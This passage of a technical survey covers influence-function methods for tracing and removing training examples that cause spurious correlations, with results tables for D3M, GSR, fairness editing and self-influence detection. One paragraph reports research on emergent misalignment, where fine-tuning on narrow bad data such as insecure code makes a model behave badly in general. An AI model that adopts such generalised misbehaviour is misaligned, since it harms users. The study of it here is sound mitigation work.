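They compared the result with adversarial training, which penalises a model if a second classifier can predict the spurious feature from the model's internal representation. The second task in the table is to decide whether a sentence's main verb ends in "-ing". The placement of "the" and "a" predicts the answer for 99.7% of the training sentences. All figures are accuracies on test data where the spurious feature predicts the class much less well or not at all.

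| Training method | Sentence length | Verb form |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 76.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial training | 78.4% | 83.4% |
| Influence tuning, all parameters | 80.5% | 88.2% |
| Influence tuning, last layer only | 82.2% | 87.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning without the spurious feature | 85.0% | – |

The gains in accuracy matter because the method directly trains the influence difference to be small, so a small difference alone would prove little.

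Han and Tsvetkov measure influence as the cosine between two gradients, with no inverse Hessian, so the measure does not estimate the leave-one-out effect. Dividing by the gradients' lengths keeps a few examples with very large gradients from ranking at the top for every input, but it also discards information about how well the model fits each example. In the last-layer version, the gradient for the correct class's weights is (p − 1)·h, where h is the vector by which the network represents a sentence and p is the probability it gives to the correct class. Since p − 1 is always negative, only the direction of h remains after normalisation, and the cosine between two gradients equals the cosine between the two representations. In this version, the method amounts to training the network to represent sentences of the same class alike, whatever their first word.

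Influence tuning requires labels for the spurious feature on at least some training examples. With labels for 20% of them, the full version reached 80.7% on sentence length and 83.9% on verb form, slightly above adversarial training with all the labels. With labels for 5%, it reached 78.2% and 81.7%, slightly below adversarial training with all the labels. These averages leave out runs that failed to fit the training data, up to two of the five in each setting. The method can reduce reliance on the spurious feature during training, but the group difference does not identify individual examples to remove.

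### Directions inside the model

Kowal and colleagues take the query from inside the network. Each layer of a network turns an input into a list of numbers, called activations, and a concept often corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers. Let a(x) be the activations for an input x and let v be the direction for the concept. The query is the product vᵀ·a(x), which measures how strongly the concept is active, and the score for training example k is

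∇(vᵀ·a(x))ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓₖ,

where both gradients are with respect to the model's parameters. With the sign convention for removal, the examples that strengthen the concept have negative scores.

The direction can come from a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to distinguish the activations of inputs with the concept from those of inputs without it. The direction can also come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. This method doesn't need labelled examples, but the user has to recognise the right feature among those the autoencoder has found.

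Kowal and colleagues tested the method on emergent misalignment, in which a language model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples starts to behave badly in general. They used four fine-tuning datasets, each made up of half harmless examples and half bad examples of one kind: misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or mathematical mistakes. They removed the examples with the most influence on the "evil" direction, fine-tuned the model again, and had another language model rate how evil its answers were. With Qwen2.5-7B, this lowered the ratings on all four datasets more than removing examples by ordinary influence scores did. Retraining gives stronger evidence for the ranking than checking whether the top examples look relevant.

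Kowal and colleagues also derive faster approximations. If they replace the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix and then ignore how the parameters affect the activations, only the product of v with the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations remains. An even simpler version, the vector filter, scores a training example by how active the concept is when the model processes it. For 1,000 examples, the vector filter took 57 seconds and the full method took 1,170. The vector filter's results were often comparable with those of ordinary influence functions, but they point out that it also gives high scores to texts the model learns little from because they resemble what it would write anyway.

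For a spurious feature, the vector filter would also pick out examples that reduce the model's reliance on the feature, such as the landbirds on water in Waterbirds. Even the full method measures how strongly the network represents the water, not how much the network uses it to choose the label. A network could represent water clearly and still classify by the bird. The influence contrast avoids this problem because it measures the effect on the model's output.

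### Mapping influence onto pixels

Training feature attribution, a method from 2025, maps influence onto the pixels of the training images. In principle, this can show whether a picture of a gull is influential because of the bird or the water behind it. A simple way to make such a map is to calculate how the influence score changes with each pixel of the training image, keeping the model's parameters and the Hessian fixed.

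In the three-example model, the spurious and core values take the place of pixels. Example B has a score of −0.188 on the spurious weight. A small increase in its spurious value would change the score by −0.125 per unit, and a small increase in its core value would change it by +0.111 per unit. A stronger water background would therefore make B contribute more to the model's reliance on the background, and a more recognisable bird would make it contribute less.

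The user doesn't need to name the feature in advance, but has to notice it on the map and see that it is a problem. The 2020 study by Adebayo and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that users will always do this. They showed 54 people heat maps of the parts of a test image that a dog classifier used, and asked how likely they would be to recommend the classifier for sale, on a scale from 1 to 5. When the classifier relied on backgrounds, most participants noticed that the maps highlighted the wrong part of the image. The median ratings for the three kinds of map were 2, 2 and 3, compared with 4, 4 and 3 for a normal classifier, but some participants still recommended it.

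### A controlled test on language models

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence scores find the training texts from which a language model learned a known property. They trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For each property, they trained one model on the full corpus and another on the corpus without the sentences that contain the property. They kept only the test questions that the first model answered correctly and the second did not. Removing the sentences appears to have changed the answers to these questions.

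Four of the properties are rules of English grammar, and the test questions are pairs of sentences that differ in one respect. A model answers correctly if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability:

- **Quantifiers after "there":** "There are few cars" is correct, but "There are all cars" is not.
- **Question word order:** "Which girls ran?" is correct, but "Which ran girls?" is not.
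- **Negative polarity items,** words such as "anymore" that usually need a negation: "I'm not playing anymore" is correct, but "I'm playing anymore" is not.
- **Reflexives:** "The boy hurt himself" is correct, but "The boy hurt herself" is not.

For each remaining pair, they computed the influence contrast of a sample of five million training sentences and counted how many of the top ten contained the property. They compared three methods. GradSim is the cosine between gradients, TrackStar corrects for curvature with a matrix built from the gradients themselves, and K-FAC uses the Kronecker-factored approximation. All three normalise the gradients, so their contrast isn't exactly the estimated effect on the difference between two losses. These are the results for the largest model:

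| Property | Accuracy with the sentences | Accuracy without them | Pairs tested | Top-ten hits, GradSim | Top-ten hits, TrackStar | Top-ten hits, K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 69 | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| Question word order | 58.7% | 44.5% | 191 | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Negative polarity items | 86.0% | 54.0% | 33 | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
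| Reflexives | 75.0% | 49.9% | 354 | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

K-FAC did best on all four properties. The results were weaker for facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. At most 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both parts of the fact for the model trained on the general corpus, and at most 26% did for a model trained on Wikipedia. TrackStar did best on facts, with K-FAC close behind.

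Some of the test questions may not depend on the removed sentences. Each model was trained only once, and the two models in a pair saw their data in different orders. For question word order, removing the sentences turned 191 correct answers wrong and 49 wrong answers correct. For facts in the Wikipedia model, the numbers were 261 and 158. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute some of these improvements to the removal of competing answers, but ordinary variation between training runs could produce changes in both directions. If so, there are no training sentences to find for some of the remaining questions.

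Errors in the automatic sorting of sentences also limit the precision that any method can reach. In a hand-checked sample, only 62% of the sentences sorted into the question word order group belonged there, and the sorting missed 38% of the sentences that should have been in that group. For quantifiers after "there", the figures were 93% and 22%.

The hit rates also depend on the criterion for deciding that a model has learned a pair. The main results use the total probability of each sentence, which favors shorter sentences. Correcting for length raised K-FAC's hit rate on reflexives from 30% to 46% and lowered it on negative polarity items, where only eight pairs remained, from 51% to 28%. The order of the methods did not change.

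### Word matching as a rival

The same test included BM25, a standard search method that ranks texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. BM25 does not use the model. All of its top ten sentences contained reflexives, compared with 30% for K-FAC. It matched the best influence method on question word order but did worse on the other two grammatical properties and on facts.

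The perfect result on reflexives is largely due to the test's design. The researchers identified the sentences with reflexives by searching for the words themselves, and the two sentences in a test pair differ only in such a word, so a word search is almost certain to succeed. With negative polarity items, the two sentences often differ in the negation instead, so the contrast in BM25 probably favors sentences with "not" over those with "anymore".

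For facts, the contrast made BM25 worse. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" both mention Paris, so subtracting one score from the other leaves only the difference between France and Germany. Sentences that mention France but not Paris therefore rank as high as sentences that mention both. BM25 did much better when Sindlinger and colleagues ranked the sentences by the correct statement alone.

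An investigator who suspects a particular word should therefore start with a word search, which is fast and may find more of the relevant sentences. However, it can't show which of those sentences made the model rely on the word.

The influence scores share this weakness to some extent. Sindlinger and colleagues also looked at pairs for which removing the sentences had not produced the expected change. If the scores reflect what the model learned from those sentences, they should find similar sentences clearly less often on these pairs. The hit rate was usually lower, but for reflexives and question word order the gap was small.

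### The other high-ranked examples

Many of the top ten sentences that lacked the grammatical property were still related to it. For "The boy hurt himself", K-FAC might find a sentence like "The boy hurt his knee", which also links a pronoun to its subject. For negative polarity items, it found sentences that had either a negation or a negative polarity item, but not both. A model could learn part of the rule from sentences like these, so retrieving them is not necessarily an error.

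The hits were mostly very close matches. In the largest model, 96% of the hits for reflexives contained the same reflexive as the test sentence. The hits for negative polarity items varied the most, and 17% of them contained a different item of the same kind.

For facts in the Wikipedia model, 19% of K-FAC's top ten sentences mentioned both entities, such as Paris and France, and 66% mentioned only one. The researchers counted only sentences with both entities as hits, but some of the sentences with one entity may be real causes. When the researchers removed the sentences for a fact, they also removed those that mentioned only one of its entities, unless that entity occurred at least 30,000 times in the corpus.

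Other misses were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which made up about 22% of the top ten. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these to the normalisation of the gradients, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

### When the contrast was needed

Computing the contrast requires a matched pair and knowing which sentence is correct, so Sindlinger and colleagues also ranked the training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence alone. This worked nearly as well as the contrast for quantifiers after "there", question word order and facts. For reflexives and negative polarity items, the contrast found considerably more sentences with the property.

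Ranking the sentences by the incorrect member of the pair alone was less useful for every grammatical property. "The boy hurt herself" is only one of many ways to get the sentence wrong, so it carries less information about what the model learned. The choice of matched input could matter for the same reason when an investigator adds or removes a spurious feature. A bamboo forest is only one of many backgrounds without water for a gull, and averaging the contrast over several of them would make the result depend less on that choice.

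## Removing sets of examples when group labels exist

### Sums of scores

Removing one image from thousands barely changes a network, so reducing its reliance on a spurious feature usually requires removing a whole set. The standard estimate of a set's influence is the sum of its members' influence scores. The scores are added because downweighting several examples at once sums their gradients, and multiplying that total by the inverse Hessian gives the sum of the individual parameter shifts.

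The sum of individual scores doesn't account for how the effect of removing one example can depend on which others remain in the training set. In the model with three training examples, A (the gull over the ocean) and B (the unrecognisable bird on a lake) both have a water background. Their scores for the spurious weight are +0.035 and −0.188, so the estimated effect of removing both is −0.153. Retraining on C alone changes the weight by −0.417.

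Most of the gap arises because A's effect on the spurious weight reverses when B is removed. While B is in the training set, the model's output for A is above the label, so A pulls the weight down. Without B, the output for A falls to 0.889, which is below the label, so A pulls the weight up. Removing A alone therefore raises the spurious weight by 0.114, but removing A after B lowers it by 0.167.

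Deleting every example that carries the feature also overshoots, leaving the spurious weight at −0.167. The only remaining example is a gull in a forest, so the model learns to treat a land background as evidence for "waterbird". Removing only B brings the weight to exactly zero. The aim should therefore be to bring reliance close to zero, because searching for the lowest possible value can produce a model that relies on the feature in the opposite direction.

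### Large groups in logistic regression

Summed scores do better on larger datasets. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) trained logistic regressions on five datasets, including the diabetic patient, email and digit datasets that Koh and Liang had used. For each dataset they built 1,700 sets, ranging from 0.25% to 25% of the training examples, and retrained the model without each set. Most of the sets were meant to make the estimate fail. Some contained examples with similar feature values or gradients, and others contained the examples with the most influence on one test input.

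The Spearman correlation between the summed scores and the real effects was 0.89 to 0.99, even though the scores were often much too small. On MultiNLI, where each set contained the sentence pairs written by one crowdworker, it was 0.77 to 0.86. Summed scores can therefore rank sets well without accurately predicting how much the model will change.

The estimates usually understated the effect of removing a set, but when the effect was measured as the change in loss on a test input, they understated it only for sets whose removal raised the loss. This matters for spurious features because an investigator who wants to help a group looks for sets whose removal lowers its loss, so she can't treat the estimate as a minimum. A loss can't fall below zero and flattens out as the prediction improves, so a straight-line estimate can exceed the largest possible improvement.

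Neither the high correlation nor the understatement is guaranteed. Koh and colleagues constructed artificial data in which the summed score and the Newton step, which is much closer to real retraining, had opposite signs for some sets. They also worked out what happens when the set consists of m identical copies of one example, each with leverage h. The Newton step is then the summed score divided by

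1 − m·h.

The effect of removing ten copies with a leverage of 0.05 each is twice their summed score. The divisor gets close to zero when few of the remaining examples resemble the removed ones. Removing every example with a spurious feature can also bring it close to zero, because those examples may have supplied most of the curvature in that feature's direction.

All these experiments used logistic regression, and Koh and colleagues left open whether the same patterns hold for neural networks.

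### Rescaled scores for sets

Rubinstein and Hopkins extend their rescaled scores to sets by dividing each example's score by one minus its leverage and adding up the results. They tested this on five logistic regression tasks with images, text and sound, removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples. The rescaled sums were nearly always closer to the real effects than the plain sums, which were usually too small. On images of cats and dogs, the plain sums also put the sets in the wrong order, because how much they understated the effects depended on how the researchers had chosen the set.

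The same correction helps explain why plain sums usually rank sets well. If most examples have similar leverage, rescaling multiplies all the scores by nearly the same factor and leaves their order unchanged.

Rescaling corrects for each example's own leverage, but not for the overlap between the examples in a set. For the ten identical copies, it raises the estimate by only 5% when it should double. The overlap also causes large errors in the three-example model:

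| Removed | Sum of plain scores | Sum of rescaled scores | Real change in w₂ | w₂ after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | −0.153 | −0.136 | −0.417 | −0.167 |
| A and C | +0.125 | +0.409 | +0.250 | 0.500 |
| B and C | −0.097 | +0.045 | −0.083 | 0.167 |

The rescaled scores are exact for every single removal in this model, yet their sums are less accurate than the plain ones for all three pairs, and the sum for B and C has the wrong sign. Rubinstein and Hopkins prove that summed rescaled scores stay close to the Newton step if the set has at most

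1 / (2·δ·C)

examples, and if some further quantities are small. Here δ is the largest overlap xᵢᵀ·H⁻¹·xⱼ between two different examples, ignoring its sign, and C is one divided by one minus the largest leverage. In the three-example model δ is 0.25 and C is 3.27, so the limit is 0.6 and the guarantee doesn't cover any pair.

For linear regression on n examples with d random features, they estimate that the sums are reliable for sets much smaller than n/√d. The test with cats and dogs used 9,600 images and 2,048 features, so n/√d is about 212. Examples that share a spurious feature overlap more than random ones do, so the safe limit for them is probably lower.

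### The search for the best set

Waterbirds has more than 10²⁰⁰ different sets of 100 training images, too many to compare. Additive scores make the search easy, because the k examples whose removal should lower a query the most are the k with the most negative scores. Rubinstein and Hopkins keep their rescaled scores additive partly for this reason.

The resulting set is the best only according to the estimate. If k is 2, the sorted list for the three-example model gives B and A. Removing this pair actually does lower the spurious weight more than removing any other pair, but it overshoots. If the investigator removes only examples with negative scores, she removes B alone and gets the best result. In a larger dataset, many examples have negative scores, and removing all of them may also overshoot.

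A more careful search removes a few examples, retrains, and computes the scores again. In the three-example model, A's score becomes −0.037 after B is removed, so A's effect has changed direction. The spurious weight is already zero by then, so the investigator should stop. Recomputing the scores takes more compute, but each sum of scores then only has to estimate the effect of removing a few examples.

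### D3M: from group losses to a set of images

D3M, short for Data Debiasing with Datamodels, applies this kind of search to deep networks. Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues, in *Improving Subgroup Robustness via Data Selection* (2024), assume that the validation set has group labels but the training set does not. The method has five steps:

1. Train the network on all the training data and compute its average loss on each group in the validation set.
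2. Use TRAK to estimate how much each training example contributes to the margin of each validation example. The margin is log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class.
3. Average these estimates within each group, which gives every training example one number per group.
4. Combine the group numbers into a single alignment score, with more weight on groups that have a high loss.
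5. Remove every training example with a negative alignment score and retrain.

The weight of group g in step 4 is

exp(ℓ_g) / Σ exp(ℓ_g′),

where ℓ_g is the group's average loss and the sum runs over all groups. Suppose the losses on Waterbirds are 0.05 for landbirds on land, 0.4 for landbirds on water, 1.2 for waterbirds on land and 0.15 for waterbirds on water. Waterbirds on land then get 47% of the weight, compared with 25% if all groups counted equally. Jain and colleagues avoid putting all the weight on the worst group because a network may do badly on several groups at once.

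A negative alignment score means the example lowers the weighted margin, so removing it should raise the margin. Under the sign convention for removal, its influence score on the margin would be positive. *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, the preprint of the same work, describes using an ensemble of 100 networks, each trained on half of the data, for the TRAK estimates. Training this ensemble takes far more computation than the final retraining.

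Jain and colleagues tested D3M on Waterbirds, MultiNLI and two tasks that use the CelebA portraits. The first is the usual task of recognising blond hair. The second, CelebA-Age, is to tell young people from old, and its training set has four times as many young women and old men as young men and old women.

They compared D3M with several other methods. Just Train Twice trains a second network that gives more weight to the examples the first one got wrong. DFR keeps a trained network's features and fits new last layers on a balanced validation set. Balanced sampling draws the groups equally often during training, subsampling cuts every group down to the size of the smallest, and Group DRO is the training method of Sagawa and colleagues. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent:

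| Method | Group labels needed | CelebA-Age | CelebA-Blond | Waterbirds | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 56.7 | 45.9 | 57.9 | 67.2 |
| Just Train Twice | Validation | 61.0 | 81.6 | 63.6 | 72.6 |
| DFR | Validation | 70.4 | 88.4 | 89.0 | 74.7 |
| D3M | Validation | 75.6 | 90.0 | 87.2 | 76.0 |
| Balanced sampling | Training and validation | 75.6 | 88.4 | 81.2 | 68.4 |
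| Subsampling | Training and validation | 68.5 | 88.3 | 85.5 | 67.8 |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 74.8 | 90.6 | 72.5 | 77.7 |

D3M does best among the methods that need only validation labels, except on Waterbirds. DFR has an advantage there because it trains directly on the validation set, which has more waterbirds on land than the training set. The results have no error bars, so differences of a point or two may not mean much.

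On CelebA-Age, D3M removed about 10,000 of the 50,000 training images. Jain and colleagues call this number small, and it is a fifth of the training set, compared with the 30,000 images that subsampling removes. They do not give the number removed for the other datasets. Removing every image with a negative score took out slightly too many, as one might expect from an estimate that ignores interactions between images. They suggest trying several numbers and choosing the one with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set, which requires retraining the model for each number.

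### Would balancing the groups do as well?

D3M tends to remove images from the majority groups, which also makes the groups more equal in size. That alone might explain a gain in worst-group accuracy, so the gain does not prove that the scores found the right images.

Jain and colleagues tested this on CelebA-Age by removing as many images as D3M does, but at random, either from the whole training set or only from the majority groups. D3M raised worst-group accuracy more than either. The scores therefore contain information about individual images beyond their group membership. A stricter control would remove as many random images from each group as D3M does.

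Simple balancing often comes close to D3M when training group labels are available. Balanced sampling matches D3M on CelebA-Age without discarding any images. On Waterbirds, subsampling reaches 85.5% with only 224 training images, 56 from each group, while D3M reaches 87.2%. The gap is much wider on MultiNLI, where subsampling keeps only 9,126 of 206,175 sentence pairs. Subsampling seems to work well when the network already has good features from earlier training, and badly when it needs the discarded data to learn the task. D3M's clearest advantage is that it doesn't need group labels for the training set.

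D3M may also have succeeded because it removed mislabeled images. Jain and colleagues used CelebA-Age's other annotations to find which kinds of portraits had the most negative scores. These included "young" people with gray hair and "old" people with bushy eyebrows or a five o'clock shadow. Many of these portraits had labeling errors, such as platinum blond hair annotated as gray. Errors in hair color do not affect training, which uses only the age labels, but some age labels may be wrong too. An old woman labeled "young" would be counted in a majority group, but training on her image would push the network to misclassify old women. Balancing the groups would keep many such images, while D3M could remove them.

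Part of the gain may therefore come from removing images with wrong age labels, but the results can't show whether it does. An image could harm accuracy on the worst group, as its score indicates, even if it has little to do with reliance on gender. *Better than Balancing*, an earlier workshop paper by Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues, described the removed examples as driving reliance on the spurious correlation. The published results show that group accuracy improved, which is only indirect evidence for this. A direct test would change the gender in a portrait, measure how much the predicted age changes, and compare that change before and after the removal.

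### Reweighting instead of removing

Deleting an image sets its weight to zero, but an investigator can also lower the weight partway, or raise it. Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, do this with a method called GSR, which retrains only the network's last layer. They split the group-labelled validation set into two halves, a target set and a set for choosing between models, and then proceed as follows:

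1. Hold out part of the training set, for example a tenth, and train the network on the rest in the ordinary way.
2. Freeze all layers except the last, and fit the last layer to the held-out examples, with equal weights at first.
3. Compute the influence of each held-out example on the loss of each group in the target set, and combine the results with more weight on groups that have had high losses.
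4. Raise the weights of examples that help to reduce this combined loss and lower the weights of those that increase it, with zero as the minimum.
5. Refit the last layer with the new weights and repeat from step 3.

With a penalty on the size of its parameters, the last layer is a logistic regression with a single minimum, so the influence formula gives the exact derivative of each group's loss with respect to each example's weight. The layer is also small enough to compute its Hessian directly. The examples must come from outside the network's training data because the network already fits that data so closely that reweighting it has little effect.

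Recomputing influence after each small step accounts for much of the interaction between examples that a sum of scores ignores. In the three-example model, A's effect on the spurious weight reverses when B's weight falls to 0.375. Lowering B's weight gradually and recomputing influence along the way would reveal this reversal, but choosing all removals at the start would not.

Qiao and colleagues report worst-group accuracy over five seeds. In CivilComments, a model classifies online comments as toxic or not, and the groups are based on the identities the comments mention.

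| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA-Blond | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 | 60.8 |
| Balanced sampling | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 70.0 | 82.0 |
| DFR | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 | 81.5 |
| GSR without the Hessian | 87.5 | 86.3 | 74.7 | 68.9 | 79.4 |
| GSR | 92.9 | 87.0 | 78.5 | 71.7 | 82.5 |

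GSR averages one point higher than DFR, which uses the same group labels. The advantage comes from the two text datasets, while GSR ties with DFR on Waterbirds and does slightly worse on CelebA.

The version without the Hessian is more informative about the influence scores because it changes only how the examples are scored. It updates the weights by the dot product of the gradients, and it does worse on all four datasets, by 5.4 points on Waterbirds. This is some of the best evidence that accurate influence estimates matter for group accuracy. The result is for a convex last layer, where the inverse Hessian is exact, and may not carry over to full networks.

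GSR's learned weights also differ from those that simple group balancing would give. Minority groups gained weight overall, but the best models did not give the groups equal totals, and weights varied widely within each group. One of the highest weights on Waterbirds went to a waterbird in front of a mixed background of land and water. When Qiao and colleagues assigned wrong class labels to as many as 40% of the held-out examples, worst-group accuracy fell only slightly, because GSR gave weights close to zero to nearly all the mislabeled minority examples, which group balancing would have weighted heavily.

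The network learned its features in ordinary training, and GSR changes only how the last layer uses them, so these weights don't identify the images that taught the network to recognise backgrounds. If a tenth of Waterbirds is held out, the weighted examples include only about six waterbirds on land.

The baseline scores also differ widely between the two sets of results. On Waterbirds, Group DRO scores 72.5% in the comparison by Jain and colleagues and 91.4% in this one, while Just Train Twice scores 63.6% and 86.7%. Differences in networks and training settings probably account for much of this. D3M's 87.2% is well above the lower score for each method, but below Group DRO's higher score and about level with Just Train Twice's.

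### Influence on fairness measures

Group labels often describe people, and the query can then be a measure of unequal treatment. *Fair Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Sattigeri, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) uses two such measures for a classifier that answers yes or no. The demographic parity gap is the difference between the shares of two groups that receive a "yes". The equalised odds gap is the sum of two such differences, one among people whose correct answer is "yes" and one among people whose correct answer is "no". The paper computes both gaps from the classifier's probabilities instead of its final answers so that they have gradients.

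Sattigeri and colleagues prove that, if the linear estimate is accurate, the best set to remove contains every example whose removal narrows the gap. D3M uses the same rule for its query. Sattigeri and colleagues got better results by removing only the k examples with the most influence and choosing k on a validation set. One reason is that the linear estimate becomes less accurate as the set grows. The rule can also remove too many examples, because a sum of many negative scores may predict a gap below zero, which is impossible for an absolute difference. Removing them could actually produce a gap that favors the other group.

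They add the estimated parameter shifts to the trained parameters and use the edited model directly, instead of retraining without the selected examples. In the three-example model, editing out B would leave a spurious weight of 0.063, while retraining without B gives zero. The fairness results are valid for the edited model, but they don't show how fair a model retrained without the examples would be.

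On the Adult dataset, the task is to predict whether a person's income is above a threshold, and gender defines the groups. Removing the influence of 500 training examples reduced the demographic parity gap from 0.18 to 0.01 on test data. On CivilComments, with groups based on whether a comment mentions Muslims, a linear classifier on the language model BERT gave these results:

| Measure used as the query | Method | Gap | Balanced accuracy |
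|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Ordinary training | 0.246 | 58.4% |
| | Penalty on the gap during training | 0.185 | 57.5% |
| | Influence editing | 0.011 | 57.1% |
| Equalised odds | Ordinary training | 0.314 | 57.3% |
| | Penalty on the gap during training | 0.133 | 57.9% |
| | Influence editing | 0.125 | 58.6% |

The editing nearly eliminates the parity gap and reduces accuracy only slightly, but accuracy was already low before the editing. A classifier that gives every comment the same answer has a balanced accuracy of 50% and a parity gap of zero.

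Parity is also a poor query for most spurious features. On the Waterbirds training set, where the background usually matches the bird, a perfect classifier would have a parity gap of 0.84 between water and land backgrounds. Removing examples to close this gap would make the classifier worse. Equalised odds compares birds of the same class on different backgrounds, so a perfect classifier has no gap.

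### Lost accuracy and other spurious features

When Jain and colleagues removed a fifth of the training data, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each group) rose from 83.4% to 91.5% on Waterbirds and from 78.0% to 81.1% on CelebA-Age. But balanced accuracy gives rare groups as much weight as common ones, so it can rise even if the network makes more mistakes on data with the original proportions.

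A test on ImageNet gives more direct evidence. Jain and colleagues sorted the validation images of a few classes into groups by hand and applied D3M to one class at a time. For red wolves, grouped by whether the animal's coat was red, worst-group accuracy rose from 22.6% to 52.4%, while overall ImageNet accuracy fell only from 64.0% to 63.7%. Qiao and colleagues, by contrast, report that GSR lowers mean accuracy and describe this as a common tradeoff for better worst-group accuracy.

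Khani and Liang studied the cost of removing a spurious feature itself. In one of their tests, a network had to tell from a portrait whether a person was wearing lipstick. One version also received the information whether the person was wearing earrings, which is the spurious feature, and the other did not. These are the accuracies, averaged over 50 runs:

| People in the portraits | Share of the data | With the earring feature | Without it |
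|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| All | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Removing the spurious feature raised accuracy for the groups where it had been misleading, lowered accuracy for the groups where it had been helpful, and slightly lowered accuracy overall. Removing training examples can shift accuracy between groups in a similar way. In another test by Khani and Liang, the overall drop in accuracy from removing a spurious feature shrank as the amount of training data grew, which suggests that deleting data could make the drop larger.

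They also show that removing one spurious feature can increase reliance on another. Suppose a linear model has only one training example, in which a core feature and two spurious features all equal 1 and the target is 2. The smallest weights that fit this example are ⅔ on each feature. Without one of the spurious features, the weights on the core feature and the other spurious feature both rise to 1. On the lipstick task, removing hair color as an input made the network slightly more sensitive to earrings.

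Removing examples can create a new spurious feature. In one CelebA-Age experiment, Jain and colleagues removed five whole categories of portraits with very negative average scores, including all the "young" people with blond hair and all the "old" people with sideburns. Worst-group accuracy rose from 56.7% to 68.4%, but every remaining blond person in the training set was labeled "old", and everyone with sideburns was labeled "young". A network could learn both rules. The test groups were based only on age and gender, so worst-group accuracy would not reveal mistakes on young blond people. D3M usually removes individual images instead of whole categories, which makes such an extreme case less likely, but it also uses only labeled groups.

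## Finding the examples without group labels

D3M needs group labels on the validation set to compute each group's loss. Without these labels, an investigator needs another signal to separate the examples that follow the spurious rule from those that contradict it. No method can do this in every case. As *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* points out, one could always define a group containing only a classifier's mistakes, which would make worst-group accuracy zero. Methods without group labels therefore assume that the groups of interest differ in how the model learns them. For example, minority examples may have unusually high self-influence, or predictions on a hidden group may depend on different training examples than other predictions do.

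### Why minority examples have high self-influence

Self-influence estimates how much the loss on a training example would rise if the model had not trained on it. A network that has learned to associate water with waterbirds can correctly classify an image of a gull over the ocean without having trained on it, because hundreds of other images teach the same rule. The rule gives the wrong answer for a gull in a forest, so the network has to learn that image more or less individually.

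The simplified Waterbirds model, which computes w_b·b + w_g·g from the bird and the background, shows how large the difference can be. In logistic regression, an example's self-influence is

p² · xᵀ·H⁻¹·x,

where p is the probability the model gives to the wrong label and x contains the example's two features. Suppose the model uses only the background and gives a probability of 95% to the label that matches it. Then p is 0.05 for majority images and 0.95 for minority images, which makes p² 361 times as large for the minority. The rest of the formula measures how unusual the features are, and it is 19 times as large for the minority because there are 19 times as many majority images. Together, these factors make the self-influence of a minority image nearly 7,000 times that of a majority image.

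If the model uses only the bird, p is the same for all images and the ratio falls to 19. In a real network, minority images would then be harder to tell apart from images that are unusual for other reasons, such as one where leaves hide half the bird. So the best time to compute the score is after the network has learned the background but before it has learned the bird.

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derive when such a period exists in a simplified model of a very wide network. Let β_c and β_s be the strengths of the core and spurious features, and let α be the share of majority examples. At the start of training, the core feature raises the margin of every example at the rate β_c/2. The spurious feature raises the margin of majority examples at the rate β_s(2α − 1)/2 and lowers that of minority examples at the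 same rate. If

β_s(2α − 1) > β_c,

the loss on minority examples at first rises above log 2, the loss from guessing with equal probabilities, while the loss on majority examples falls below it. In Waterbirds α is 0.95, so this happens if the background is at least 1.11 times as strong as the bird. With a weaker spurious feature, both losses fall from the start and are harder to tell apart.

### Self-influence as a detector

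Jung, Song and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence*, tested whether self-influence finds minority examples. They selected as many top-ranked examples as there were minority examples and measured the precision, meaning the share of the selection that really belonged to the minority. For ordinary self-influence, it was mostly below 25%. On a version of CIFAR-10 in which each class usually has its own type of image corruption, precision also fell as training went on. They therefore compute the score on a network that relies heavily on the spurious feature:

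1. Train a network for five epochs with a loss called generalized cross-entropy, which gives more weight to examples the network already finds easy.
2. Compute the self-influence of every training example, using only the last layer.
3. Select the 100 examples with the highest scores in each class.
4. Repeat these steps from three random starting points, and keep only the examples selected every time.
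5. Take the model that needs correcting and fine-tune all its layers for 100 steps. Each step uses the selected examples and an equal number of random other examples, which count a tenth as much.

After five epochs, the network is not at a minimum of its training loss, so the derivation of the influence formula does not apply. The score is useful here only for detecting examples, not for predicting how retraining without them would change the model.

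The table compares the precision of plain self-influence with that of the modified score, before the repetition in step 4. In the colored digits, each digit usually has its own color. Random selection would have a precision equal to the minority share.

| Dataset | Minority share | Plain self-influence | Modified score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored digits | 0.5% | 31.9% | 92.1% |
| | 2% | 39.4% | 82.9% |
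| | 5% | 37.9% | 44.0% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.5% | 63.3% | 38.3% |
| | 2% | 20.2% | 50.5% |
| | 5% | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| | 20% | 41.1% | 69.5% |
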